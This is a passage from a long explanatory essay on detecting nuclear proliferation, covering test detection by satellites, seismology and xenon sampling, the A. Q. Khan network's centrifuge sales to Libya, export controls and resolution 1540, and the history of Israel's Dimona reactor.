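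They badly underestimated the depth of both shafts. They put one at no more than 150 metres, based on the size of the tower, and the other at 77.5 metres, based on the number of steel casings lying beside it. The laboratory estimated that containing a 20-kiloton explosion takes 270 metres of rock, and that the required depth grows with the cube root of the yield. (A kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tonnes of TNT.) By this rule, the shafts seemed able to contain only 3.5 and 0.5 kilotons, which was oddly small for a first test. IAEA inspectors later measured them at 385 and 216 metres, enough for about 58 and 10 kilotons.

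A second Livermore report, in 1978, used a geological paper to identify the mistake. The site was sand for the first 75 metres and granite below, and only the sand needed casing. South Africa had ordered six granite cutters and returned one unused. Since each cutter lasts for 23 to 30 metres, the analysts estimated that the second shaft was 169 to 227 metres deep. The photographs had shown where to look, but the depth estimate relied on the geological paper and the order for drilling equipment.

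South Africa abandoned the site under American and Soviet pressure. The warning had come unusually early, since South African officials later said they did not yet have enough HEU and had planned a trial without it. The warning did not stop the programme. Richelson's *U.S. Intelligence and the South African Bomb* credits American agencies with judging in 1977 that outsiders could delay the bomb but not prevent it. South Africa built six bombs in the 1980s and never tested one. It also put a building over one of the shafts to hide any future preparations from satellites.

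### The double flash of 1979

On 22 September 1979 the American satellite Vela 6911 recorded two pulses of light from somewhere over the South Atlantic or southern Indian Ocean. The Vela satellites carried light sensors to detect nuclear explosions in the air, which produce a distinctive double flash. The explosion first heats the surrounding air until it glows. The expanding shock wave then becomes opaque and hides the hotter gas inside, so the light dims. As the shock wave cools, it turns transparent again, and the gas inside shines through in a second pulse that lasts about 100 times as long as the first. The second pulse peaks at roughly 42 × Y^0.44 milliseconds for a yield of Y kilotons. The second peak Vela 6911 recorded came at 53 milliseconds, which implies a yield of just under two kilotons.

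A White House panel of scientists under Jack Ruina, an engineering professor, concluded in 1980 that the signal probably did not come from a nuclear explosion, mainly because the Vela satellite's two sensors disagreed. One sensor was more sensitive, so their readings of a distant light should have kept a fixed relationship. They did during the first pulse but not the second, which suggested a source close to the satellite. The panel proposed that a tiny meteoroid had hit the satellite and knocked off fragments that reflected sunlight into the sensors.

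Wright and De Geer, in *The 22 September 1979 Vela Incident*, dispute this. The same sensors' readings also drifted apart during a French test in 1974, about a tenth of a second after the explosion. The panel had compared the 1979 signal with 12 confirmed tests, but its plots of those tests stopped at the point where such drift usually begins. Wright and De Geer also argue that most fragments from an impact would have flown away from the sensors' field of view. However, the drift began much earlier in 1979 than in the French test, which weakens their argument. They attribute the difference to the satellite's age. This is plausible, since the satellite was more than two years past its design life, but hard to check.

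Air Force planes found no fallout, and no other satellite detected the flash, though cloud or a poor viewing angle could explain that. In a second article, De Geer and Wright (2018) point to iodine-131 in the thyroids of sheep slaughtered in south-eastern Australia that October and November. Iodine-131 has a half-life of eight days, so it must have been produced recently, and the winds could have carried it there from the suspected site. Underwater microphones also picked up sounds that the US Naval Research Laboratory traced to the area of the Prince Edward Islands, south-east of South Africa. The laboratory's full report is still secret.

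The light, the iodine and the sounds agree in time and place, which makes a test considerably more likely than a meteoroid, but they don't identify who carried it out. Carter wrote in his diary in February 1980 that his scientists increasingly believed Israel had done it. In *New Evidence on 22 September 1979 Vela Event*, Burr and Cohen (2016) explain that his government was in no hurry to confirm this because American law would have required sanctions on Israel, which had signed a peace treaty with Egypt six months before the event. The dispute over the physical evidence allowed Washington to avoid reaching a conclusion. A senior defence intelligence official called the Ruina report a "whitewash".

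### North Korea's six tests

North Korea announced its tests, so outsiders knew who was responsible, but they still had to establish that the explosions were nuclear and how large they were. Seismologists can show that something exploded, but conventional explosives shake the ground in the same way. Radioactive gas can confirm that an explosion was nuclear if enough escapes.

An underground explosion pushes the rock outwards in every direction. The first waves to arrive, called P waves, are pulses of compression, so the ground at every station first moves up. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other, and the first movement is up at some stations and down at others. The sliding also produces stronger shear waves, which shake the ground from side to side, and stronger slow waves along the surface than an explosion does. Depth also helps distinguish the two, because many earthquakes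 start deeper than anyone can drill.

One standard test for telling explosions from earthquakes compares an event's P-wave magnitude with its surface-wave magnitude. It worked poorly in North Korea, where the first explosions made stronger surface waves than expected, and seismologists had to adjust the dividing line. Comparing high-frequency P waves and shear waves recorded at stations in the region separated the explosions from earthquakes much more clearly.

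To estimate the yield, seismologists use formulas fitted to past tests. For hard, old rock a common one is

m = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ Y

where m is the P-wave magnitude and Y the yield in kilotons. The test of September 2017 had a magnitude of 6.1, so log₁₀ Y = (6.1 − 4.45)/0.75 = 2.2, and Y is about 160 kilotons. The US Geological Survey measured 6.3, which would give 290 kilotons. An error of only 0.2 in the magnitude thus changes the yield by a factor of 1.8. The rock matters even more. With a formula fitted to tests in Nevada, m = 3.92 + 0.81 log₁₀ Y, magnitude 6.1 would mean about 490 kilotons.

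| Test | Magnitude | Yield from the hard-rock formula | Radioactive xenon |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2006 | 4.1 | 0.3 kt | Detected in South Korea and Canada |
| May 2009 | 4.5 | 1.2 kt | None |
| February 2013 | 4.9 | 4 kt | Detected in Japan after 55 days |
| January 2016 | 4.8 | 3 kt | Inconclusive |
| September 2016 | 5.1 | 7 kt | None reported |
| September 2017 | 6.1 | 160 kt | Traces reported by South Korea |

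Most published estimates for the middle four tests are higher, often at least twice as high, because they account for how deeply North Korea buried the devices. Deeper rock is under greater pressure, so an explosion moves it less.

Xenon is the most useful gas to look for because it reacts with almost nothing and can seep through cracks that stop other fission products. Four radioactive forms matter: xenon-135 (half-life 9 hours), xenon-133m (2.2 days), xenon-133 (5.2 days) and xenon-131m (12 days). An explosion makes them all at once, so fresh gas is rich in the short-lived ones. In a reactor that runs for months, the short-lived forms decay as fast as the fuel makes them while the others build up. High ratios of xenon-135 to xenon-133 and of xenon-133m to xenon-131m, found together, therefore point to an explosion. This evidence fades fast, with the ratio of xenon-135 to xenon-133 falling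 by a factor of about 160 in three days.

After North Korea's 2006 nuclear test, a Swedish team measured xenon in South Korea within days, and American planes collected radioactive debris. About two weeks after the test, a station at Yellowknife, Canada, some 7,500 km away, detected xenon-133 that matched a release from the test site. In April 2013 a station at Takasaki, Japan, about 1,000 km away, detected xenon-133 and xenon-131m from that February's test, although less than a thousandth of the original xenon-133 remained. The ratio of the two was consistent with an explosion on the date of the test. North Korea may have let the gas out by opening a tunnel.

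Plants that make medical isotopes are the worst source of confusion. They irradiate uranium for a few days and dissolve it soon afterwards, so the xenon they release is young and can look like a bomb's. Scientists studying the Yellowknife samples had to subtract the emissions of one such plant at Chalk River, Ontario. Scientists make such corrections by calculating where the winds carried the air, and some plants now report what they release. A missing xenon signal proves little, since the 2009 explosion was plainly large enough to be nuclear and no one detected xenon from it.

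### The test-ban network and the dispute over China

Most of these measurements came from a network set up under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which bans all nuclear explosions. The plan provides for 16 laboratories and 321 stations, of which 170 would detect seismic waves, 11 would detect underwater sound, 60 would record very low-frequency sound in the air, and 80 would sample the air for radioactive particles. Half of those 80 are also meant to measure xenon. More than 300 of the 337 facilities were certified and working by 2026.

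The treaty is not in force because it needs ratification by 44 named states and lacks nine of those ratifications. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed without ratifying, Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. The network already sends data to the states that have signed, but nobody can demand the on-site inspections the treaty provides for.

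The network can detect explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more anywhere, and much smaller ones in some regions. A state could try to stay below that limit by decoupling, which means setting off the device in a large cavity. In solid rock, the blast crushes and permanently displaces the surrounding material, which generates strong waves. In a big enough cavity, the pressure on the walls is low enough that they flex and spring back. In 1966 the United States fired 0.38 kilotons in a cavity 34 metres across, left in Mississippi salt by an earlier test, and the waves were about 70 times weaker than normal. That lowers the magnitude by log₁₀ 70, or 1.85, so a fully decoupled one-kiloton test would register about 2.6 instead of 4.45. Small earthquakes and mine blasts of around magnitude 2.6 are common.

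Decoupling, or muffling a nuclear test by setting it off in a large underground cavity, is difficult to do in secret. Hiding a five-kiloton explosion in salt would take a cavity about 80 metres across, and the state would have to dispose of the rock or brine unseen and keep radioactive gas from escaping. The cavity also muffles high-frequency seismic waves less, which helps nearby stations detect the test.

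In November 2025 President Donald Trump said Russia and China were testing secretly. He gave no data, and the network had reported no nuclear explosion since 2017. In February 2026 the State Department accused China of carrying out a test on 22 June 2020 and using decoupling to hide it. It cited an event of magnitude 2.75 recorded at Makanchi, a station in Kazakhstan about 720 km from China's test site at Lop Nur. The treaty organisation confirmed that the station had recorded two very small events 12 seconds apart. It said they were far below the level at which it could identify a nuclear test, and that these data alone could not establish the cause.

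Under these formulas, a magnitude 2.75 explosion in hard rock would have a yield of about 5 tonnes of TNT if it was well coupled and more than a kiloton if it was fully decoupled. The yield of hundreds of tonnes that American officials alleged is within that range, but a mining charge or an earthquake could also produce the same magnitude. The public seismic evidence is compatible with the accusation but falls well short of proving it, and no xenon detection has supported it.

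China denies the charge. *Holding the line* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, presents China's 30-year halt to testing as proof of restraint. Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that American officials had raised their doubts in quiet talks with Beijing. On 30 September 2026 the United States set off conventional explosives underground to improve its detection of small nuclear tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026). Trevithick's *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (2026) links the experiment to the accusation against China.

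### Signs of production

Even perfect detection of tests would come too late to prevent a first bomb, because a state has to build a device before it can explode one. Some states, such as South Africa, never test. Earlier warning has to come from detecting the plants that make the plutonium or HEU, which are harder to detect from far away than tests.

Reprocessing has the clearest signature. It releases krypton-85, an unreactive gas that is difficult to trap, from the spent fuel. With a half-life of 10.8 years, the gas survives storage of the fuel but also builds up in the atmosphere. Producing 8 kg of weapon-grade plutonium creates roughly 130 trillion becquerels of krypton-85 (a becquerel is one decay per second). The French reprocessing plant at La Hague releases about that much every few hours.

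Detection ranges are therefore short. Japanese scientists at Tsukuba regularly detected krypton peaks from the Tokai reprocessing plant about 60 km away, but krypton from a small hidden plant would soon fade into the background. In 2003 American officials told reporters that sensors near North Korea had picked up raised krypton levels, which supported North Korea's claim to be reprocessing. *Remote detection of nuclear activities* (Science & Global Security, 2018) describes a modelling study in which fixed detectors or aircraft could easily monitor Israel's plant at Dimona, whose location is known. Searching the whole Middle East for an unknown plant would take random air samples over a wide area. Far fewer samples would be needed, according to the study, if La Hague and Sellafield stopped releasing krypton, though the krypton already in the air would take decades to decay.

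A reactor has to release its heat into the air or a river, where analysts can detect it. They have tracked the old reactor at Yongbyon by the steam from its cooling tower and, after North Korea demolished the tower in 2008, by the warm water flowing into the river. Infrared cameras on satellites can detect such heat, and ordinary photographs can show the snow or ice it has melted. Heat reveals a reactor only once it is running, but satellite photographs can reveal one during construction, unless the builders disguise it, as Syria did at Al Kibar.

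A centrifuge plant has neither signature. It splits no atoms, so it makes no krypton or xenon. The gas inside the machines is below atmospheric pressure, so a leak mostly lets air in. Traces of uranium escape, but they settle or thin out quickly, so they help mainly inspectors who can get close. The 1,000-centrifuge plant that Marvin Miller described would fit in an ordinary workshop and give off at most about 1/250 as much heat as the Yongbyon reactor. Even daily satellite photographs of that workshop might give an analyst no reason to examine it further.

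## The Libya shipment, catch-all controls and resolution 1540

The best time to discover a hidden centrifuge plant is often before it runs, while its owner is still buying parts. Libya tried to buy a whole enrichment plant from A. Q. Khan, who had taken Urenco's centrifuge designs to Pakistan. Suppliers in at least seven countries worked on the order, and export licensing did not stop them. In October 2003, American and British intelligence services had the BBC China, a ship carrying thousands of parts for the plant, diverted to Italy.

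### A plant made to order

Khan had built a network of European suppliers and middlemen to equip Pakistan's own plant. *AQ Khan Redux* (2023), a commentary from the London defence institute RUSI, describes how he later used the network to sell the same technology abroad. Iran received centrifuge drawings and samples in the late 1980s, and North Korea received about two dozen centrifuges around 2000.

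Buhary Syed Abu Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai, organised much of the trade. He had met Khan while selling air conditioners to Khan's laboratory. According to the Malaysian Police's *Press Release by Inspector General of Police* (2004), Tahir told detectives that in the mid-1990s Iran paid about $3 million in cash, delivered in two briefcases, for two containers of used centrifuges.

Libya approached Khan in 1997. It had little industry, so it wanted everything ready-made. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2004) lists 20 complete centrifuges of an older type, the L-1, and most of the parts for another 200. In 2000 Libya received two samples of the faster L-2, and it then ordered 10,000 more. It also acquired documents on how to design and make a bomb. The CIA thought Libya had paid $100 million in all, but when told this figure, the Libyans said they had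 thought the price was $200 million.

Ten thousand centrifuges, each with a capacity of about 5 SWU a year, could make roughly nine significant quantities of weapon-grade uranium a year from natural uranium. Libya had far too little uranium hexafluoride to feed them. The network had delivered one large cylinder holding about 1.6 tonnes, which contained less than a fifth of the uranium needed for one significant quantity. It had promised 20 tonnes, enough for two significant quantities.

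An L-2 plant of that size needs about a million parts, so Khan's associates divided the work. Turkish businessmen supplied electrical equipment and aluminium castings. A Swiss engineer, Friedrich Tinner, arranged for valves and other components, and a workshop near Johannesburg built the pipework. Machine tools came from Spain and Italy for a factory where Libya would make the parts it could not buy.

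Many of the parts that do not spin came from Scomi Precision Engineering, a Malaysian firm with about 30 permanent staff. Tahir gave it an order worth 13 million ringgit, or about $3.4 million, and said the parts were for the oil and gas industry. Tinner's son Urs supervised production from April 2002. He took back each drawing when the part was finished and erased the copies on the firm's computer, saying he was protecting trade secrets. Scomi sent four consignments to a trading company in Dubai between December 2002 and August 2003. The network relabelled the last one "used machinery" there and loaded it onto the BBC China, according to a press account reposted by OODA Loop (2004).

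### Why licensing missed it

Scomi bought 300 tonnes of aluminium from the Singapore subsidiary of a German metal company, Bikar. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's dual-use list covers aluminium tubes more than 75 mm across, but only if the alloy can reach a tensile strength of 460 megapascals. A delivery note in the Institute for Science and International Security's *A Selection of Internal Bikar Metal Asia Invoices, Delivery Notices, and Facsimiles* lists tubes 212 mm across. But Scomi ordered two common grades that reach only about 300 megapascals, so the sale needed no licence. The tubes were for outer casings, which stand still and do not have to be especially strong.

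Scomi cut each tube into two casings, and these finished parts were on the suppliers' trigger list. The same shipment held molecular pumps, grooved sleeves that help maintain the vacuum around the rotor, which were also on the list. But Malaysia did not belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and its nuclear law did not cover such parts. The Malaysian police concluded that Scomi had broken no law.

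The police also argued, wrongly, that the Additional Protocol, which Malaysia had not yet signed, would not have covered the parts because they had ordinary uses. The Protocol requires states to report exports of listed equipment, and the list includes both casings and molecular pumps. The police's claim that the parts were hard to recognise was better supported. Experts from Malaysia's nuclear licensing board studied photographs and could not say that the parts belonged to a centrifuge, and an ordinary customs officer would have been less likely to recognise them.

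South Africa was a member of the suppliers' group, so weak laws do not explain what happened there. In 1999 Tahir asked Gerhard Wisser, an engineer he knew in the country, to find a manufacturer for some pipework. He said it was for a refinery in the United Arab Emirates and offered a commission of $1 million. Wisser took the job to Johan Meyer, whose company Tradefin spent three years building a two-storey system to feed gas through 1,000 centrifuges. Meyer admitted he knew it was for a nuclear plant. His lawyer said he had built it in an open part of the factory, where any visitor could see it.

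The Los Angeles Times' *New Branch Found in Nuclear Network* reports that the United States asked South Africa to look into Tradefin in December 2003. The police found only records of one imported lathe. They did not raid the factory until September 2004, when they found 200 tons of equipment in 11 shipping containers, packed in the order the Libyans would need to open them. The newspaper's estimate that the plant could have made several bombs' worth of uranium a year looks too high, because 1,000 centrifuges at 5 SWU a year each would need more than a year to produce one significant quantity.

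### The diversion to Taranto

The CIA had penetrated the Scomi factory by August 2003, when the last consignment left Malaysia, and satellites followed it to Dubai. Urs Tinner later said on Swiss television that he had worked with the agency. American officials at first said that the two intelligence services had discovered the cargo in late September, according to HeraldNet's *Parts interception may have forced Libya's hand*. The earlier date is more believable because the officials were still protecting their sources and would not say where the parts came from.

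Washington alerted the German government, which contacted the ship's German owners. The company agreed to divert the BBC China after it left the Suez Canal, and a US Navy ship escorted it to port, according to DW's *German Ship Seized with Uranium-Making Parts for Libya* (2004). The BBC China reached Taranto, in southern Italy, on 4 October, less than two days from Libya. American and Italian officials gave the captain the numbers of five containers, unloaded the containers and drove them to a guarded warehouse. The ship's manifest did not mention the centrifuge parts.

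The Malaysian police listed more than 25,000 parts from the five containers. The parts included 2,208 casings, enough for less than a quarter of the centrifuges Libya had ordered, but no rotors.

The search missed a container of L-2 components, which arrived in Libya in March 2004. Libya was cooperating by then and reported the container itself. The IAEA said it had "escaped the attention" of the authorities who seized the cargo, and IAEA officials told Arms Control Today that it had been on the BBC China all along. Nobody has publicly explained why it took five months to arrive when the ship had been two days from port. Published accounts disagree about whether the components came from Malaysia or, according to a Reuters report in Business Recorder, from Turkey.

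Tahir claimed that other goods also got through. He said a Turkish supplier's castings had been on the same ship, and that he had sent electrical cabinets and voltage regulators to Libya through Dubai two weeks after the seizure. If he was telling the truth, the intelligence services knew much more about one factory's output than about the rest of the order.

American officials called the seizure the first success of the Proliferation Security Initiative, which President George W. Bush had launched in May 2003. Its members promise to search suspect ships and aircraft where their own laws already allow it, for example in their ports. The initiative gives them no new right to stop a foreign ship on the high seas. More than 100 states have endorsed it, but China has not.

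Arms Control Wonk's *PSI Lacks Sweet Libya Skills* (2005) cites research by the journalist Wade Boese that disputes the American claim. The operation depended on a cooperative shipping company and a cooperative port, and the United States could have asked Germany and Italy for both without the PSI. But all the governments involved had recently joined the PSI, which may have made them quicker to agree.

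### What moved Libya

On 19 December 2003 Libya announced that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. It wanted an end to American sanctions, and had begun secret talks with the United States and Britain that March, shortly before the invasion of Iraq. By September its leader, Muammar Gaddafi, had agreed in principle to let British and American experts visit, but his officials had set no date, and he seemed to be losing interest. The experts arrived in Libya within two weeks of the seizure.

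American diplomats and White House officials gave the seizure much of the credit. But the Arms Control Association reports that a senior American intelligence official told journalists it was not the trigger, because the talks had already been under way for some time. According to the Mail & Guardian's *UK, US agents let nuclear parts slip past to Libya* (2004), IAEA officials believed that Gaddafi had told the Americans about the shipment himself to show good faith.

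The IAEA officials' version is hard to accept because the CIA had informants inside the network who could have supplied the same information. Libya was also still taking deliveries from Khan while it negotiated, so it had probably not yet decided to give up the nuclear programme. Sanctions, and perhaps fear prompted by the Iraq war, explain why Libya was willing to talk. The seizure best explains why it then opened its nuclear sites so quickly. Before the seizure in October, Libya could have offered its chemical weapons, which Washington already knew about, and denied the rest. Afterwards, American and British negotiators could prove what Libya was buying without revealing their informants. In *Cooperation in the Libya WMD Disarmament Case*, Tobey concludes that such intelligence persuaded the Libyans they were unlikely to succeed.

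Libya also had little to give up. In more than 20 years it had run only two successful high-speed tests of L-1 centrifuges, both without uranium. Inspectors found the L-2 parts still in their boxes. A uranium conversion plant bought in the 1980s had arrived without instructions. Most of the centrifuge equipment was shipped to the United States between January and March 2004.

In February 2004, nearly seven years after Libya first contacted him, Khan confessed on Pakistani television to selling nuclear secrets. President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him at once, and Pakistan did not let the IAEA or American investigators question him.

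### Catch-all controls

Some governments already had a rule for goods such as Scomi's aluminium, called a catch-all control. It requires an exporter to get a licence for an unlisted item if the exporter knows, or the government has told it, that the item may be used in a weapons programme. The United States and several European countries introduced such rules in the early 1990s, as they learned how much unlisted equipment Iraq had bought. The European Union adopted a common version that took effect in 1995, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group added one to its guidelines in 2004.

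The "know" test places the duty on the exporter. Under EU law, a company that is aware of a weapons use must tell its government, which then decides whether the sale needs a licence. The American rule also counts a company as knowing if it is aware that a weapons use is highly probable or deliberately avoids finding out. Companies therefore have to look for warning signs, such as a customer who cannot explain what a machine is for, pays in cash or gives a freight agent as the final address. Large manufacturers employ staff to do this. A workshop with 30 employees usually does not, and it risks losing the order if it asks too many questions.

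Under the "is informed" test, the government writes to the exporter to say that a particular sale requires a licence. The government may have intelligence that the exporter lacks, so this test catches sales by honest companies that a buyer has deceived, but only if the government finds out in time and is willing to reveal what it knows.

Scomi's case shows that both tests can fall short. If the police are right that its managers believed Tahir, a "know" test would not have applied to them. Malaysia could have used an "is informed" test to stop the exports, but the CIA and MI6 did not approach the Malaysian police until 10 November 2003, a month after the seizure. An earlier warning might have kept three consignments out of Libya, but it might also have exposed the informant and let the rest of the network scatter.

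A Dutch prosecution over a 2001 shipment to Pakistan failed because the government had not promptly told the exporter that the catch-all rule prohibited the sale. The exporter, Henk Slebos, a businessman and old friend of Khan's, had sent steel bearing pieces to an institute in Rawalpindi. *Slebos Bottom Bearing Preforms* (Lewis, 2006) relays a trade-press report that there were 10,000 pieces and that they matched the bottom bearing of an early Urenco centrifuge. Pakistan had given up that design by about 1985, so the pieces were probably for one of Khan's foreign customers. Slebos apparently did not dispute sending them. The court acquitted him on this charge but convicted him of other illegal exports to Pakistan.

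The acquittal was legally reasonable, since a trader cannot obey a ban on an unlisted item if nobody has told him about the ban. But it means officials have to identify the item, trace the customer and send the letter before the goods leave. For a part that takes a few days to ship, they may have less time than the IAEA has to detect missing plutonium.

Customs officers have even less information. They can compare a listed item with its licence, but for an unlisted one they see only a container and a description such as "used machinery". They cannot open every box, so in practice they depend on warnings from elsewhere. A refusal in one country may also achieve little if a company in another, unaware of the refusal, sells the same item. Members of the suppliers' group share their refusals, but neither Malaysia nor the United Arab Emirates belonged to it.

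### Resolution 1540

The UN Security Council tried to close this gap on 28 April 2004 with resolution 1540, which binds every UN member, including states that have not joined the NPT or the suppliers' group. States must not help non-state actors obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and must make it a crime for them to make, acquire or move such weapons. States must also account for and guard the relevant materials, police their borders, and control both exports and goods that only pass through their territory, as Libya's did through Dubai.

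The resolution defines a non-state actor as someone acting without any state's lawful authority. The ban on assistance therefore covers a private dealer such as Tahir more clearly than a government buying for itself. Whether Khan acted with his government's authority is still disputed. The duty to control exports does not depend on the answer, because it applies whoever the customer is.

A committee of the Security Council's 15 members oversees the resolution, helped by a small group of experts. It collects reports from governments, checks their laws against a long list of obligations and matches states that need help with others that offer it. It cannot inspect ports or punish anyone. The resolution requires "appropriate effective" controls without defining them, and sets no penalty for a state that has none. The Council could impose sanctions under its general powers, but it has treated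 poor implementation mainly as a lack of money and skill.

Some governments objected in 2004 that the Security Council's 15 members were making law for the whole world. A negotiated treaty would have had more legitimacy, but it would have taken years, and the states with the weakest controls could have stayed out.

In November 2022 the Council extended the committee's mandate to 30 November 2032, with the next full review due by the end of 2027. By the committee's 2022 review, 185 of the UN's 193 members had sent in at least one report, up from 176 at the 2016 review. These figures are weak evidence of enforcement, because a government can report a law that its customs service never uses. The United Arab Emirates passed an export control law in 2007, and Malaysia followed in 2010, six years after the resolution. Malaysia seems to have acted mainly because it had new leaders and the United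 States offered political and economic benefits.

### Whether controls still hold programmes back

Kemp, who studied about 20 national centrifuge programmes, argues that better laws would not solve the main problem, which is that nearly all states could now build a basic 1960s-type centrifuge without foreign help or controlled goods. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that he found 14 countries had acquired centrifuges with minimal staff and technical resources. Australia's programme, for example, began with two engineers and had at most six researchers in its first three years. LobeLog's *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* reports that Kemp wants governments to put less effort into restricting supply and more into changing states' reasons for wanting a bomb.

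The political scientist Lisa Langdon Koch, in *Frustration and Delay* (2019), argues that controls are useful even when they do not block a programme completely. A state that cannot buy openly has to pay middlemen, accept poor parts or choose a slower method. The delay gives its leaders time to lose patience and other governments time to apply pressure. *Gas Centrifuges and Nuclear Proliferation* adds that Pakistan, Iraq, Iran and North Korea could not make centrifuges on their own and relied on illicit purchases abroad.

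Kemp's successful cases include Italy and Sweden, industrial countries that were not trying to hide a bomb programme and could buy ordinary machine tools freely. They show that a small team can build a centrifuge, but not that a state under suspicion could do it as easily. Pakistan's and Iraq's purchases show that buying was more convenient than making, but they don't show that the two countries had no alternative.

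Cases in which supplies ran short are more informative. Tighter licensing stopped some of Iraq's centrifuge parts in the late 1980s, yet within about three years Iraq was testing prototypes built with German help. It had no working plant when the 1991 war began. Libya made much less progress, and by December 2003 the network had delivered no rotating parts for the 10,000 L-2 machines. Tradefin was also supposed to make rotors, but dropped the job because it could not get the special steel in South Africa. Rotors and the steel for them are among the most tightly controlled items, so the shortage fits Koch's argument, but it is unclear whether export controls caused it.

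Kemp accepts part of this. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, he says that Libya, and possibly Iraq, were held back by their own political and bureaucratic institutions, and that barriers to technology can make such weaknesses worse. On that view, controls hinder states that cannot run a research programme much more than states that can. Kemp also asks whether a state can eventually make a simple centrifuge, while Koch asks how much time and trouble it takes, so a delay of several years would support her argument and still be consistent with his.

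The length of the delay matters most for policy, but the evidence on it is poor. A fair test would compare how long programmes took with and without foreign parts, accounting for each country's industry and the priority its government gave the work. For most programmes, the staff numbers and budgets needed for that comparison are not public.

A recent American case offers some support for both of them. On 9 April 2025 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on five Iranian companies and one individual for supporting Iran's nuclear programme. It said that one company, Atbin Ista, had helped Iran's centrifuge manufacturer buy components from foreign suppliers, and that another, Pegah Aluminum Arak, had made aluminium products for the same manufacturer. The Treasury does not have to prove such accusations in court before it acts. If they are correct, Iran was still buying components abroad about 40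 years after it began work on centrifuges. Export controls could interfere with those purchases, but not with aluminium products made in Iran.

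## Israel, Pakistan and Syria, where the formal layers failed

Libya gave up its nuclear programme before it had a working plant, but Israel and Pakistan built bombs. American scientists visited Israel's reactor eight times without finding the plutonium plant on the same site. The United States knew what Pakistan was building, but wanted its help in a war. Syria's plutonium reactor went undetected until a few months before it could have started, and Israel destroyed it in 2007.

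### A French reactor in the Negev desert

France agreed in October 1957 to build Israel a reactor near Dimona. French companies also helped build an underground reprocessing plant there, which Israel kept secret. Like India's CIRUS, the reactor used natural uranium and heavy water. Norway sold Israel 20 tonnes of heavy water in 1959, in return for a promise of peaceful use and a right to inspect. Norway used that right once, in 1961, before the reactor was running.

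Israel said the reactor's power was 24 megawatts, enough to make up to 9 kg of plutonium a year, or about one significant quantity. Most outside estimates of its power are higher.

Almost none of the formal layers existed yet. The IAEA was less than three months old when France signed, there was no NPT, and suppliers had no common export rules. The United States heard about the project in mid-1960 from an American businessman talking to its diplomats in Tel Aviv, according to the National Security Archive (2015). When the ambassador asked about the site, an Israeli official improvised and said it was a textile plant. In December 1960, Prime Minister David Ben-Gurion told parliament that it was a research reactor for peaceful purposes. But i24NEWS's *Evidence shows US knew about Israeli nuclear program in 1960s* describes an American intelligence report from the same month that linked the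 project to weapons.

### Eight visits to Dimona

*Kennedy, Dimona and the Nuclear Proliferation Problem*, by Cohen and Burr, recounts how President John F. Kennedy insisted on periodic inspections of Dimona. In July 1963 he warned Israel's new prime minister, Levi Eshkol, that American support could suffer without reliable information about the site. Kennedy wanted two visits a year. Israel allowed about one, and treated the American scientists as guests of the government who could not arrive unannounced or choose where they went. In September 1962 Israeli hosts took two of these scientists to Dimona on a surprise detour from a sightseeing trip and gave them about 40 minutes there. Later visits usually lasted a day. According to later accounts, false walls hid the lifts to the underground plant. The outside world first saw pictures of the plant in 1986, when a former technician, Mordechai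 Vanunu, gave his photographs to the Sunday Times.

The visit to Dimona on 30 January 1965 was badly misleading. According to Haaretz, the team found no "weapons-related activities" and thought the site was suffering from budget cuts and low morale. Two days later Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor who had just met Israel's leaders, told the American embassy he was nearly certain that Israel had begun a weapons project. The National Security Archive's *Duplicity and Self-Deception* (2020) finds that most officials in Lyndon Johnson's administration wrongly believed it had not. A visit of a few hours, on a route chosen by the Israelis, could not justify that belief, but a clean report suited officials who did not want a quarrel with Israel.

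Israel also needed uranium. In November 1968 the freighter Scheersberg A left Antwerp with about 200 tonnes of uranium concentrate, which a West German company had bought in Belgium, supposedly for processing in Italy. By most accounts, the crew transferred it to an Israeli ship in the Mediterranean. Within months Euratom, the European inspectorate, detected through its accounting that the cargo had never reached Italy. The loss amounted to many significant quantities of natural uranium, but European governments kept it secret until 1977.

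### What Washington accepted

Israel assembled its first nuclear devices just before the June 1967 war. Carl Duckett, a senior CIA official, later recalled that the agency told President Johnson in 1968 that Israel had the bomb, and that Johnson ordered it to tell nobody else. That autumn Paul Warnke, a Pentagon official, tried to make Israel sign the NPT as a condition of the sale of 50 Phantom jets, but Johnson let the sale go ahead without that condition.

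In July 1969 Kissinger, by then national security adviser, told President Richard Nixon that the minimum American aim might be to keep Israel's possession of the bomb from becoming publicly established. Nixon met Prime Minister Golda Meir alone that September. No record of their conversation has been released, but later documents indicate that Israel would not test or announce a weapon, and that Washington would stop pressing it to sign the NPT. The American visits to Dimona ended that year. Israel still neither confirms nor denies having nuclear weapons, and Washington's reluctance to explain the 1979 flash over the southern ocean fits that policy.

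The United States detected Israel's nuclear project in 1960 but failed in the early 1960s to confirm that it was meant to produce weapons. Unrestricted inspections might have mattered then, because Israel had no bomb and Kennedy was willing to threaten relations with Israel. By 1969, inspections would only have confirmed a weapons program that Nixon had decided to accept.

### The missing uranium at Apollo

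Some American officials suspected that Israel had also obtained HEU from a factory in Apollo, Pennsylvania, where the Nuclear Materials and Equipment Corporation (NUMEC) made fuel for the US Navy and other customers. In 1965 the Atomic Energy Commission found that more than 90 kg of uranium-235, nearly four significant quantities, was unaccounted for. At the time the commission relied heavily on charging companies for material they lost, and assumed that this would keep them careful.

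The case for a diversion rests on secret CIA evidence, NUMEC's business links with Israel, and a 1968 visit to the plant by four Israelis, some of them intelligence officers. Duckett told nuclear regulators in 1976 that the CIA believed the uranium had gone to Israel. The agency had reportedly found traces of HEU near Dimona that matched American material. If the match was sound, it is the best evidence of a diversion, but the laboratory results remain secret.

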